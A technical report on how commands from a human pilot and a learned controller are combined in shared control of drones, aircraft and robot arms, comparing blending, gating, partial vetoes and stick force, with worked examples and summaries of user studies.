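# Arbitration between pilot inputs and learned controllers in shared control

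## What does it mean for a pilot and a learned controller to share the controls?

In shared control, a person and an automatic controller both send commands to a vehicle or robot during a task, and the machine acts on some combination of the two. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers were working on remote robots for space. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, and the paper uses the two terms interchangeably. Any such system needs a rule for turning the two commands into one, which researchers call arbitration. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes arbitration as "who controls what and when".

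This report covers aircraft, from quadrotors (drones with four rotors) to airliners, in which a pilot shares control with a learned controller, meaning a control policy produced by training. Most automation now flying is conventional, meaning that an engineer wrote its control formula. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) describes experiments with two conventional autopilots. One multiplies the distance from the target and the speed of movement by gains, which are numbers the designer picks, and adds the results. The other adjusts its own gains in flight, but it is still conventional because its designers wrote the equations for adjusting them.

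The distinction matters because work on learned controllers in flight is scarce. Hagenow and colleagues classified 195 shared-control papers published in three leading robotics venues between 2020 and 2024. Twenty used reinforcement learning and eleven used imitation learning. Only eleven of the 195 concerned drones, with any kind of controller.

### What the stick asks for

In an older aeroplane, the pilot's column and pedals pull on cables or hydraulic valves, which move the hinged surfaces on the wings and tail. Fly-by-wire puts computers between the pilot's controls and these surfaces. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how the computers interpret the pilot's input and move whatever surfaces will produce the intended change of flight path, while sensors feed the aircraft's response back to the computers.

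In "normal law", the mode an Airbus uses when everything is working, pushing or pulling the sidestick commands a load factor (lift divided by weight, which the people on board feel as g) rather than a surface angle. According to *Flight Control Laws*, an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, the load factor is proportional to stick deflection at any airspeed, and a centred stick commands 1 g, which keeps the aircraft level. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll, as the aviation blog Trend Vector (2013) explains. After enough failures, the system drops to "direct law", where stick position directly sets surface position. The throttle sets engine thrust, and on many newer aircraft that signal also passes through a computer.

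The same computers enforce limits. Airbus (2023) lists protections against excessive speed, extreme pitch and too high an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), which would stall the wing. According to SKYbrary, a pilot who holds the sidestick fully to one side in normal law gets at most 67° of bank. On the Boeing 777, the controls instead grow heavier as the pilot nears a limit, and a pilot who keeps pushing can still go past it. Airliners were using these two different rules to arbitrate between pilots and computers long before anyone trained a controller to fly.

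On a drone, a mode switch determines what the sticks command. PX4's *Flight Modes (Developers)*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, describes these modes. In "acro" mode the stick commands a rate of rotation. In "stabilized" mode it commands a tilt angle, and the throttle input goes directly to the software that divides effort among the motors. In position mode, which PX4's *Position Mode (Multicopter)* recommends for beginners, the throttle stick commands climb or descent speed, and the other stick by default commands acceleration over the ground. When the sticks are centred, the drone brakes and holds its position against the wind.

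A pilot's command and a learned controller's command can be combined only if they specify the same quantity. Averaging a tilt angle with a ground speed, for example, is meaningless. A designer must therefore first choose the level of control at which to combine the commands. Conventional automation usually operates below that level, even when the pilot is flying "manually".

### Flying as a feedback loop

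Pilots rarely know in advance how far to move the stick, so they move it, see what happens and correct. For example, a pilot hovering a drone in a breeze must keep making roll and pitch inputs to stay in one spot, according to *Stabilize Mode*, a page in the manual for the open-source autopilot ArduPilot. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) describes a pilot in this situation as "in the loop", meaning that the pilot's commands are more or less continuous and depend at least partly on the difference between what the aircraft is doing and what the pilot wanted.

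The loop has a delay in it, from the pilot's reactions and from the aircraft's own systems. A standard description, the crossover model, holds that pilots adapt to whatever they are flying so that pilot and aircraft together behave, over the range of frequencies that matters, in one simple way. Written as an equation in time, with y for the aircraft's response and e for the error the pilot sees, it is

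dy/dt = ω_c · e(t − τ)

The error shrinks at a rate proportional to its size τ seconds earlier, where τ is the delay and ω_c measures how strongly the pilot and aircraft together correct the error. The loop settles only if ω_c times τ stays below π/2, about 1.57. The limit on ω_c is therefore about 5.2 per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds, and about 3.1 per second with a delay of 0.5 seconds. Above that limit, corrections arrive so late that they add to the error, and the pilot's inputs help drive the aircraft's oscillation. The National Research Council notes that the usual first remedy is to let go of the stick, but that a pilot in a demanding manoeuvre may not be able to.

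When a learned controller sits between the stick and the motors, its behavior becomes part of what the pilot is steering. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) warns that if the system consistently ignores a user's input, the input gets worse, because people rely on seeing the effects of their own actions. An arbitration rule could therefore choose the better of two commands at every instant and still leave the pilot flying badly.

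### How a controller learns to fly

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the set of numbers describing the situation at one moment, an *action* is a command the controller can issue, and a *reward* is the score it receives after each step. In Lunar Lander, a video game Reddy and colleagues used for their first experiments, the state has eight numbers: the craft's position, velocity, angle and rate of turn, and whether each leg is touching the ground. There are six actions, because the side thrusters can fire left, right or not at all while the main engine is on or off. The reward subtracts points for speed and tilt, adds a large bonus for landing at the right site, and subtracts a large penalty for crashing or leaving the area.

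Imitation learning needs no reward. It uses recordings of a competent pilot, the demonstrator, that pair each state with the action the demonstrator took. Training adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded state is close to the recorded action. The resulting controller copies the demonstrator's habits, good and bad. It is least reliable in states the demonstrator never encountered. This is a problem in flight because one small error can carry the aircraft into such a state, where the next error is likely to be larger.

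In reinforcement learning the controller tries actions, usually in a simulator at first, and training makes the ones that lead to more reward more likely. The difficulty is that consequences come late. Cutting the engine may cost nothing now and cause a crash three seconds on. Many methods therefore estimate an *action value*, written Q(s, a): the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with distant rewards usually counting a little less than near ones. One common method, Q-learning, uses the fact that the values of the best possible policy must agree with each other from one step to the next:

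Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state that follows, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Training shrinks the gap between the two sides. A controller flying alone would then take the action with the highest Q. Q also gives a value for the pilot's action, so a rule for sharing control can take into account how much worse that action is than the best one available.

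### Why keep both parties?

The best reason to keep a pilot alongside a controller that flies well is that the pilot may have information the controller lacks. Reddy and colleagues had people land a real quadrotor on a pad with its camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair or a door. The controller received the pad's position as an input and could land there precisely, but only the person knew which object the camera should face. More training would not have helped, because none of the controller's inputs included that choice.

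Other arguments rest on ability and are weaker. Eraslan and colleagues suggest that a human pilot may be better at noticing that something has gone wrong, while an autopilot is better at executing a command quickly and accurately. Farhadi and colleagues, writing mostly about medical devices, want the human to lead because automatic systems often lack common sense and a grasp of human values. These claims depend on the particular controller and can go out of date more easily than the claim about private goals.

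None of this shows that sharing control is the right way to use both the pilot and the controller. The pilot could instead state the goal and let go of the stick. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues advocate shared control, but in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (2018) they concede that there was not yet solid evidence for one of its main claimed advantages, that it avoids the known problems of handing control back and forth.

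### Trading, supervising and acting together

Eraslan and colleagues sort the possibilities into three forms:

- **Trading.** The automation flies until an emergency, and then the human takes over.
- **Supervising.** The human supplies goals or setpoints, such as a target altitude, and the automation does the flying.
- **Acting together.** Both contribute to control on the same time scale.

They call all three "shared control", but Abbink and colleagues define the term more narrowly, requiring the human and robot to be in the same cycle of perceiving and acting at the same time. They cite an older formulation by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, in which sharing means both are active at once and trading means they take turns, so their definition excludes trading. They also require a task that either party could perform alone "under ideal circumstances". The camera landing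 meets that requirement only if ideal circumstances include telling the controller which object to face.

The following sections compare rules for when the pilot and controller act together and for when they switch between acting together and trading control. They cover the switch because a pilot who overrides a controller has stopped sharing control and started trading it, often at a bad moment. Eraslan and colleagues built their designs, which cover trading and supervising, in response to autopilots that disengage when they stop being effective and leave the pilot with an aircraft already in trouble.

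### One descent under four rules

At a given moment, the pilot commands u_h, the learned controller would command u_r, and the vehicle receives the applied command u. Arbitration is the rule that produces u from u_h and u_r.

Suppose a quadrotor is 12 metres above a landing pad, and its sticks command speed in every direction. The pilot pulls the throttle fully down, which under PX4's default settings commands a descent of 1 metre per second. She also steers left at 0.4 metres per second because she has noticed a cable across the right side of the pad. The controller's state doesn't include cables, and it would command a straight descent at 0.4 metres per second. If any descent faster than 0.6 metres per second is unsafe in the current wind, the pilot is descending too fast but is right to steer left.

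| | Down (m/s) | Left (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's command, u_h | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Controller's command, u_r | 0.4 | 0 |
| Applied by an equal blend | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Applied by a gate | 0.4 | 0 |
| Applied by a partial veto | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Applied with force on the stick | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.4 |

A *blend* is a weighted average of the pilot's input u_h and the controller's input u_r, u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r, where the arbitration weight α is the controller's share. At α = 0.5, the drone still descends too fast and makes only half the sidestep. Raising α to two-thirds slows the descent to 0.6 but shrinks the sidestep to 0.13.

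A *gate* applies either the pilot's command or the controller's in full. In this case the pilot's descent fails the gate's check, so the gate switches to the controller and the drone descends gently towards the cable.

A *partial veto* removes only the unacceptable part of the pilot's input. It gives the best result in this example because the limit supplied was correct. With a learned controller, the limit may come from estimated action values, and where the estimate is wrong, the veto removes input the pilot had reason to give. Conventional drones already use a simple partial veto. Below 5 metres, PX4 by default limits descent to 0.7 metres per second, however far down the pilot pushes the stick.

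With *force on the stick*, motors push the stick towards the controller's command, and the stick's final position sets the applied command. A pilot gets everything she asked for if she holds firm and the controller's descent if she relaxes, though most people would end up with something in between. She also feels the disagreement in her hand before the drone moves. Under the other three rules, unless a display shows the disagreement, she has to notice that the drone isn't doing what she asked.

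## What happens when the two commands are averaged?

Weighted averaging is probably the most common rule in shared control. Trautman's *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) calls it a de facto standard and cites eight papers on robotic wheelchairs that use it. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012) calls it policy blending (a policy assigns an action to each situation) and points out that several older assistance schemes use the same formula with different choices of α, the controller's share.

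If α jumps from 0 to 1 when a robot's hand gets near an object, the robot takes over for the final grasp. If α rises gradually and stops at a maximum below 1, the robot helps more as it gets closer but never takes over.

Nearly all the experiments on blending in this section used robot arms, real or simulated, which tolerate bad blending better than aircraft do. An arm given two equal and opposite velocity commands stops, because they average to zero, but an aeroplane given two equal and opposite bank commands levels its wings and carries on straight ahead at full speed.

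### Timid and aggressive weights

Dragan and Srinivasa made α depend on confidence, which they measured as

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance from the user's arm position to the robot's target, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Confidence is 0.5 when d is half of D. The weight α has two versions. The timid version raises α with confidence up to a ceiling, so the user always keeps some control. The aggressive version gives the robot full control as soon as confidence passes a low threshold.

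Eight students used both versions to steer a robot called HERB, which copied their arm movements through a motion tracker. They had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. The experiment varied the version of the weight, the difficulty of the grasp, and whether the robot's own policy was right. A right policy directed the robot toward the correct object, and a wrong one directed it toward whichever object was closer to the user's arm, which at the start was the wrong object. Each student tried all eight combinations.

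The average attempt took about 28 seconds. A wrong policy added 30.1 seconds, a hard grasp added 22.9 and the aggressive version added 19.4. Since everyone did every combination, the averages work out to roughly 13 seconds with a right policy and 43 with a wrong one. Attempts were slowest when the robot was both wrong and aggressive.

The experiment made the robot's policy wrong in half the trials, so the 19.4-second penalty doesn't show that aggressive help is worse in general. When the policy was right, the two versions took about the same time on easy grasps, and the aggressive one was faster for every user on hard grasps. The aggressive version would have looked better overall with a more reliable policy.

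The confidence measure did little to protect users because it measured how close the robot's target was, and a wrong target can be very close. In the wrong-policy trials, confidence started out highest for the object the user didn't want.

Users mostly preferred the faster version. Everyone favoured aggressive help on hard grasps when the policy was right, and timid help when it was wrong. On easy grasps with the right policy, some chose the timid version although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Users also said that they no longer trusted the aggressive version once they had seen the robot make a mistake, and that they couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. In a longer paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the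 user, and who the user is.

### Two safe routes with a crash between them

A better measure of confidence would help when the controller is wrong, but Trautman describes a problem that occurs even when the pilot and the controller are both right.

Suppose a drone is flying towards a mast. The pilot banks 20° left to go round it, and the controller commands a bank of 20° right. Either would work. Counting left as negative, an equal blend gives

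u = 0.5 × (−20°) + 0.5 × 20° = 0°

and the drone flies straight into the mast. Changing the weight doesn't help much. In general the applied bank is 40α − 20 degrees. If the drone needs at least 12° of bank in either direction to clear the mast, α must be at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. At 0.8 or more, the controller overrides a pilot who was already safe. At 0.2 the drone just clears the mast, and all the controller has contributed is to use up the pilot's margin.

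A pilot who notices the drone flying straight may bank harder. If the controller then commands a harder bank the other way, the two commands can keep cancelling each other out, which a later section covers.

### Why averaging assumes one good answer

Trautman derives the average from a more general rule, and the derivation shows what averaging takes for granted.

Instead of a single command, suppose the controller supplies a curve over all possible commands, high where a command is safe and efficient and low where it isn't. In the simplest case this is a bell curve with its peak at u_r and variance σ_R. A second bell curve, with its peak at u_h and variance γ, scores how well each command agrees with the pilot's. A small γ ties the vehicle closely to the pilot. The best command is the one that maximises the product of the two:

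exp(−(u − u_h)²/2γ) × exp(−(u − u_r)²/2σ_R)

Maximising this product means minimising (u − u_h)²/γ + (u − u_r)²/σ_R. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(u − u_h)/γ + (u − u_r)/σ_R = 0

and solving for u gives

u = [σ_R/(σ_R + γ)] u_h + [γ/(σ_R + γ)] u_r

This is the blending formula, with σ_R/(σ_R + γ) as the pilot's weight and α = γ/(σ_R + γ) as the controller's. If σ_R = 3 and γ = 1, the pilot's weight is 3/4 and the controller's is 1/4. The pilot's weight grows with σ_R because a wide curve means that many commands are almost as good as u_r, so moving toward the pilot's command makes the result only slightly worse.

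Blending is therefore the best rule when each party's curve has a single peak. At the mast, the controller's curve should have two peaks, one on each side, with a deep valley between them. Blending with the weights of 3/4 and 1/4 anyway gives a bank of 10° left, and the drone still hits the mast.

Keeping both peaks fixes this. Suppose the controller's curve has its highest peak at 20° right and another at 16° left, each with a variance of 3. Multiplying by the pilot's curve shrinks each peak by a factor of exp(−distance²/(2(σ_R + γ))), where distance is measured from the pilot's command. The right-hand peak is 40° away, so its factor is exp(−200), or effectively zero. The left-hand peak is 4° away, so its factor is exp(−2), or about 0.14. The left-hand peak therefore dominates, and averaging the pilot's command with it gives 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 16 = 19° left. The drone clears the mast on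 the pilot's side, with a 1° correction from the controller.

Trautman proves that if either curve has more than one peak, the blend is generally not the best command, however agreement with the pilot is measured. Trautman reports no experiments. The remedy also needs a controller that can supply the second peak, and many learned controllers output only one command per state. If half the demonstrations go left round the mast and half go right, a network trained to minimise squared error will learn to fly down the middle, even before its command is blended with the pilot's.

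### Inferring the goal before blending

In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), the robot infers what the user is trying to do, computes a command that would help, and blends it with the user's command. The paper gives a simple method for guessing which of several known goals the user has in mind. For each goal, the method adds the cost of the path so far to the minimum cost of finishing, then subtracts the minimum cost of reaching the goal from the start. The result is the user's excess cost if that is the goal. The probability of each goal is proportional to exp(−excess) multiplied by its prior probability.

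For example, suppose a drone could land on either of two pads, A and B, and a direct flight to either uses 10 units. The pilot has used 6 units so far. From here pad A would take another 5 units and pad B another 8, so the excess over a direct flight is 1 for A and 4 for B. Since exp(−1) is 0.37 and exp(−4) is 0.018, and the pads were equally likely at the start, the probability of pad A is 95%.

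This helps when the pilot and controller disagree about the destination, but it doesn't settle which way to go round the mast, because both routes lead to the same pad. The controller would have to infer the pilot's route as well.

Trautman also objects that inferring a goal and then blending uses the same evidence twice. The pilot's stick movements determine which goal the controller pursues, and then they enter the average as u_h. Lowering the pilot's weight might correct for this, but Trautman sees no principled way to decide by how much.

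### Helping with several goals at once

Early in a flight, the pilot may not have done enough to reveal the goal. A system that waits until it is confident in one goal gives little help during that time. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoid the wait by choosing an action that is good on average over all the goals:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after that action)

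If pads A and B are side by side 30 metres ahead, flying forward brings the drone closer to both, so the controller can help even when the pilot is equally likely to want either one. If the drone is already between the pads, no movement helps with both, and the controller adds almost nothing until the pilot steers towards one of them.

Calculating the best action exactly would require planning for everything the robot might later learn about the user's goal, which is usually intractable. Javdani and colleagues approximate it by assuming that the goal will become known at the next step. They also update the goal probabilities using only the user's inputs. Otherwise, a robot's drift towards pad A would count as evidence that the user wanted pad A.

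In a user study with a robot arm, people grasped objects faster and with less input under this method than with a standard system that predicts one goal and then blends the two commands. But they tended to prefer the standard system because it left them more in control. This surprised Javdani and colleagues, since earlier work had found that people were generally happiest with the fastest system.

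### When the pilot's goal isn't on the list

All these methods assume that the pilot's goal is among those the controller knows. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows what goes wrong when it isn't.

Suppose the pilot is heading for an open field that isn't on the controller's list. The path is a poor route to either pad, so the excess costs are now 8 for A and 11 for B. Both exp(−8) and exp(−11) are tiny, but because the probabilities must add up to 1, they depend only on the ratio of these two numbers, which is the same as before. The controller again assigns a 95% probability to pad A. Any weight based on these probabilities would give the controller a large share and steer the drone towards the wrong place.

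Zurek and colleagues instead ask how well the best goal explains the pilot's inputs in absolute terms. In its simplest form, their confidence score is

β = n / (2 × excess)

where n is the number of time steps so far multiplied by the number of control axes. The pilot's share of the blend is 1/β, or 1 if β is below 1. If n is 12, an excess of 1 gives β = 6, so the pilot's share is 1/6 and α is 0.83. An excess of 8 gives β = 0.75, so the pilot has full control.

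Eleven people tested the method by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. When the robot already knew the goal, the method did about as well as ordinary blending and better than no help. When the task was new to the robot, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with the method than with ordinary blending, which pulled them towards a known goal. Their results with the method were about the same as with no help, as one would hope when the system doesn't know the goal. After the robot had seen five demonstrations of each new task, people needed fewer key presses with its help than without it.

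The method can also fail in the opposite direction. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very erratic user heading for a known goal may look like someone doing something new. The system would then withdraw its help from a person who badly needed it.

### Learning the weight

In the work described so far, a designer wrote the function that sets α. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning to find it. The paper's system, BRACE, keeps a probability for every goal. A neural network takes these probabilities, the current state and the distance to obstacles, and outputs α. During training, a simulated human supplies u_h, and the reward reflects how well the blended commands perform. This reward also adjusts the part of the system that infers the goal.

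Twelve people tried BRACE on a two-dimensional task, steering a cursor past obstacles to a target with a game controller. On average the weight started at 0.28, when the goal was unclear, and rose to 0.74. The results were:

| | Success | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 |
| User sets the weight | 86.8% | 4.50 |
| Reddy and colleagues' Q-learning method | 89.8% | 5.62 |
| Controller steps in only when its action looks better | 92.5% | 5.07 |
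| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 |

Participants also rated BRACE highly, but Farhadi and colleagues credit much of that satisfaction to its display, which showed the inferred goal and the current level of help. The arm experiments had no human participants. In a simulated pick-and-place task with a simulated user, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for the Q-learning method.

Further tests suggest that training the two parts together improves success. The success rate was 81.5% when the goal-inference part was frozen after its initial training, and 94.9% when it was trained further using the reward.

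Farhadi and colleagues also prove that the best weight falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles make the task harder. The proof assumes that there is one best weight and that results worsen smoothly on either side of it. That assumption fails for the mast, where the weights at both ends are safe and those in the middle cause a crash. BRACE's average weights of 0.28 and 0.74 both fall in the range that would hit the mast. BRACE still did well among obstacles, perhaps because the participants and the controller usually chose the same side.

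### Setting the weight from uncertainty

A simpler option is to calculate the weight directly from how uncertain the goal is. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, do this with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −sum over goals of b(g) log b(g)

where b(g) is the probability of goal g. Dividing H by its maximum, log n for n goals, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller's weight is 1 minus the result. With six objects and no idea which one the user wants, the weight is 0. If one object has a probability of 90% and the other five have 2% each, the weight is 0.73.

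Twenty people used the system to pick objects out of a container with a real robot arm. It inferred the goal from their joystick and eye movements, and on average its confidence in the target was 90% after 2.6 seconds. Picking up an object took an average of 4.40 seconds with this system, 11.22 seconds with a method that helped only when the arm got close to a target set in advance, and 24.70 seconds with one that weighted all the objects by distance.

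The experiment can't show how much of this gain came from using entropy, because only the new system used the eye tracker, and it also gave the controller an average share of 0.68, against 0.23 for the 11.22-second method. People rated their feeling of control at 5.65 out of 7 with the new system and 5.80 with that method, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The formula also has a weakness. If the probabilities are split evenly between two of the six objects, the entropy is well below its maximum and the controller's weight is already 0.61. Leaving aside the limits on its motion, the controller aims for the average position of the likely goals, which here is in the empty space between the two objects. This is the same as the mast problem, but with two goals instead of two routes. It probably did little harm here because the system usually settled on one object within a few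 seconds.

### Blending with large pretrained models

The newest experiments blend human commands with vision-language-action models. These are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three ways of combining such a model with a person at a game controller. In all three, the model has full control when the person isn't touching the controls. When the person does act, the rules are:

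- **Equal blend.** The weight is fixed at 0.5, as it is in a drone-landing system covered in the next section.
- **Takeover.** The person's command replaces the model's completely.
- **Agreement.** The weight depends on the angle θ between the two commands: α = 1/(1 + exp(−6 cos θ)).

Fourteen people tried all three in simulation, and thirteen of them also used a real arm. The model usually failed the tasks by itself.

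| Success rate | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, the equal blend was no better than no help, and it didn't reduce the users' workload. Zhou and colleagues think this was because one task required people to keep moving against the model's direction. On the real arm, all three rules did better than the person alone, and takeover, which doesn't average the commands, had the highest success rate.

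The agreement rule handles directly opposed commands well. When θ is 180°, α is about 0.002 and the pilot has almost complete control, so if the pilot commands a 20° bank to the left and the controller a 20° bank to the right, the drone would bank left. But suppose both commands also include forward motion, with the pilot steering 45° to the left of the mast and the controller 45° to the right. The angle between the commands is then 90°, α is exactly 0.5, and the drone flies straight into the mast. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their blending rules can cause collisions in such situations.

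*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach close to Trautman's. Its model generates a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. The person's joystick command guides every step, so the resulting movement should be plausible under the model and also fit what the person asked for. A setting for how precisely to follow the joystick plays the same role as Trautman's γ.

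Song and colleagues compared their method with linear blending and with the joystick alone for putting a grape in a drawer with a real robot arm. Their method produced significantly shorter paths than both and was significantly faster than the joystick alone. They explain that blending becomes ineffective when the model could produce several different movements and the one it produces conflicts with the user's command. The results give some experimental support to Trautman's argument, although they come from a single task.

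In a longer test, 17 novices rearranged objects on a table using the full system, which also let the model work alone between difficult moments. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks, compared with 96.3% with the joystick alone and 13.7% when the model acted alone on spoken instructions. The full system was slightly slower than the joystick but needed the person's input only 56.5% of the time. People found it less work than the joystick but trusted it less.

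## How does a controller learn to help a pilot whose goal it cannot see?

Goal inference needs a list of possible goals, and often there isn't one. A drone pilot may want to land on any flat patch of ground, for reasons the drone's sensors can't detect. Since 2018, several groups have trained controllers that work without a list. Most of these controllers receive the pilot's input along with the sensor readings and learn during training what that input implies about where the pilot wants to go.

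### The pilot's input as a sensor reading

Reddy and colleagues feed the pilot's command to the network as an extra observation. In Lunar Lander, their network takes the eight numbers that describe the craft, plus the keys the pilot is pressing, and estimates the value of each of the six actions. The landing site moves at random from game to game and isn't among the eight numbers, so only the pilot can see it, marked by two flags on the screen.

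The network learns how key presses relate to the landing site from the bonus for landing in the right place. If pilots mostly press left when the site is to the left, moving left after a left press earns the bonus more often than moving right. Over many games, the estimated values come to reflect this, although the network never produces an explicit guess about the site. The bonus can come from a person who presses a button after a good landing, so nobody has to describe the goal in numbers.

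A list of possible goals is still useful when one is available. In simulation, a controller that used a roughly correct model of the pilot to infer the goal from a known set of sites did better than one that received only the pilot's key presses.

### The closest action that is good enough

A controller that always took the highest-value action would often ignore the pilot. Reddy and colleagues instead apply the action most similar to the pilot's among those that are nearly the best. An action a is acceptable if

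Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − tolerance) × (Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions in the current state. Reddy and colleagues write the tolerance as α, but it has nothing to do with the weight in a blend.

Suppose the lander is sinking fast, and the pilot is firing the right thruster with the main engine off. Leaving out the two actions without steering, the network estimates these values:

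| Action | Value | Acceptable at tolerance 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Left thruster, engine on | 10 | Yes |
| Right thruster, engine on | 8 | Yes |
| Left thruster, engine off | 4 | No |
| Right thruster, engine off | 0 | No |

The cutoff is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which the pilot's action does not meet. Similarity is the number of parts, steering and engine, on which two actions agree. "Right thruster, engine on" matches the pilot's action on steering, while "left thruster, engine on" matches it on neither part. The system therefore fires the right thruster and turns on the engine, even though another action has a higher value. This partial veto overrides only the pilot's engine choice.

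At a tolerance of 0.6, the cutoff drops to 4, and firing the left thruster alone also becomes acceptable. Only the best action is acceptable at a tolerance of 0, and every action is acceptable at 1.

Subtracting Q_min keeps the rule working when values are negative. If all four values were 12 lower, the best would be −2, and no action would reach 70% of that, which is −1.4. Subtracting the worst value, −12, gives 10, 8, 4 and 0 again.

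Subtracting the worst action's value also makes the cutoff depend on how bad that action is. Suppose the worst action would cause a crash and has a value of −90 instead of 0. The range is then 100, the cutoff falls to −20, and the action worth 4 passes. The same tolerance therefore gives less protection against mediocre actions when one option is terrible.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated pilots. They trained a good controller that could see the landing site, then impaired it in two ways. The "laggy" pilot repeats its last action 85% of the time, and the "noisy" pilot acts at random 30% of the time. They also wrote a direction-only pilot, which fires a side thruster towards the site and never uses the main engine. With help, the laggy pilot's success rate rose from 15% to 29% and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. The noisy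 pilot improved by similar amounts. The direction-only pilot still landed only 6% of the time.

Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with help. The tolerance was 0.6 while they pressed a key and 0 when they didn't, so the controller took over when they let go. An extra key let them deliberately choose no thrust. Reddy and colleagues also strengthened the craft's legs, because the standard game was too hard for people.

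Every participant landed more often and crashed less often with help than without it. Each assisted pilot both landed and crashed more often than the controller did alone.

The simulations suggest why. With no pilot input, the controller landed at the site in 3% of games and crashed in 16%, so most games ended in neither. Descending to a particular spot risks a crash that a craft can avoid by staying in the air until time runs out. Whether the team did better overall depends on how many missed landings one would accept to avoid a crash.

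Participants found the help useful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent. They also thought it stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

### A quadrotor flown in turns

In the quadrotor study described earlier, in which the camera had to face a chosen object, four people flew using only the view from that camera. Each attempted 20 landings alone and 20 with help. They rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with help. The assisted pilots again succeeded more often than the controller alone, but they also crashed more often. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because the group was small.

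The tolerance settings limit the evidence further. The tolerance was 1 while the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise. A tolerance of 1 makes the right-hand side of the formula zero, so every action is acceptable. Because the controller picks the acceptable action closest to the pilot's, it always executed the pilot's input, however low its estimated value, and flew by itself only when the pilot released the keys.

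This is trading control, with the pilot switching by hand. Pilots turned the drone to face the object and then let the controller fly to the pad. The study shows that a person who knows the goal and a controller that can land precisely work well together when they take turns. It doesn't test whether filtering a pilot's commands by their estimated value helps anyone fly a real drone.

### Learning a correction

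Reddy and colleagues' rule chooses from a short list of actions, which suits keys better than sticks. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, train a controller that adds a correction, called a residual, to a continuous command:

u = u_h + u_r

Here u_r is only a correction to the pilot's input, not a complete command. If a pilot asks for 30% thrust when a soft landing needs 50%, the controller can add 20 percentage points and leave the steering unchanged.

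The training reward contains no goal. It penalises crashing and leaving the area, and it favours slow, upright flight. A controller trained on that reward alone could do well by cancelling everything the pilot did and hovering. Schaff and Walter therefore look for the smallest corrections that keep the reward high enough:

minimise the average size of u_r, subject to J ≥ d

where J is the expected total reward and d is a threshold the designer picks. In practice, training minimises the average size of u_r plus λ(d − J). The multiplier λ rises while J is below the threshold, which makes safety count for more, and falls once J is above it.

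Because J is an average over many flights, a controller can satisfy the constraint and still let a pilot crash in a rare situation, as long as the other flights go well enough to compensate.

Sixteen people tried the method in Lunar Lander and landed 90% of the time with its help. The same controller also helped them fly to a target in the air, without further training. This ability to help with different tasks is the main attraction of leaving the goal out of the reward.

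In another study, 16 people flew a simulated quadrotor to a floating target. They controlled thrust and turning forces directly, without the stabilising software that normally makes drones easy to fly. Eleven of the 16 had a statistically significant fall in crash rate, but only seven had a significant rise in successes. Participants often complained that the controller overrode their commands in order to stabilise the drone, so they ran out of time before reaching the target.

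The reward probably explains the complaint. It favours low speed and level flight, but a quadrotor has to tilt to move sideways. A controller trained this way cannot easily distinguish a pilot who tilts the drone to reach a distant target from one who is losing control.

Robot-arm users have made similar complaints about other kinds of help. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) compared a new assistant with two existing ones in a 12-person study. Participants said that one of these, Zhou and colleagues' blending system, SAPS, "often resisted their inputs", and that the other kept interrupting because it predicted the wrong goal.

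### Adding noise and taking it away

Both methods described so far need a reward for training and, at some stage, a real or simulated pilot to practise with. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) use only demonstrations of good flying. They train a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, by adding random noise to the demonstrated actions and teaching the network to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce an action that a demonstrator might have taken in the current state.

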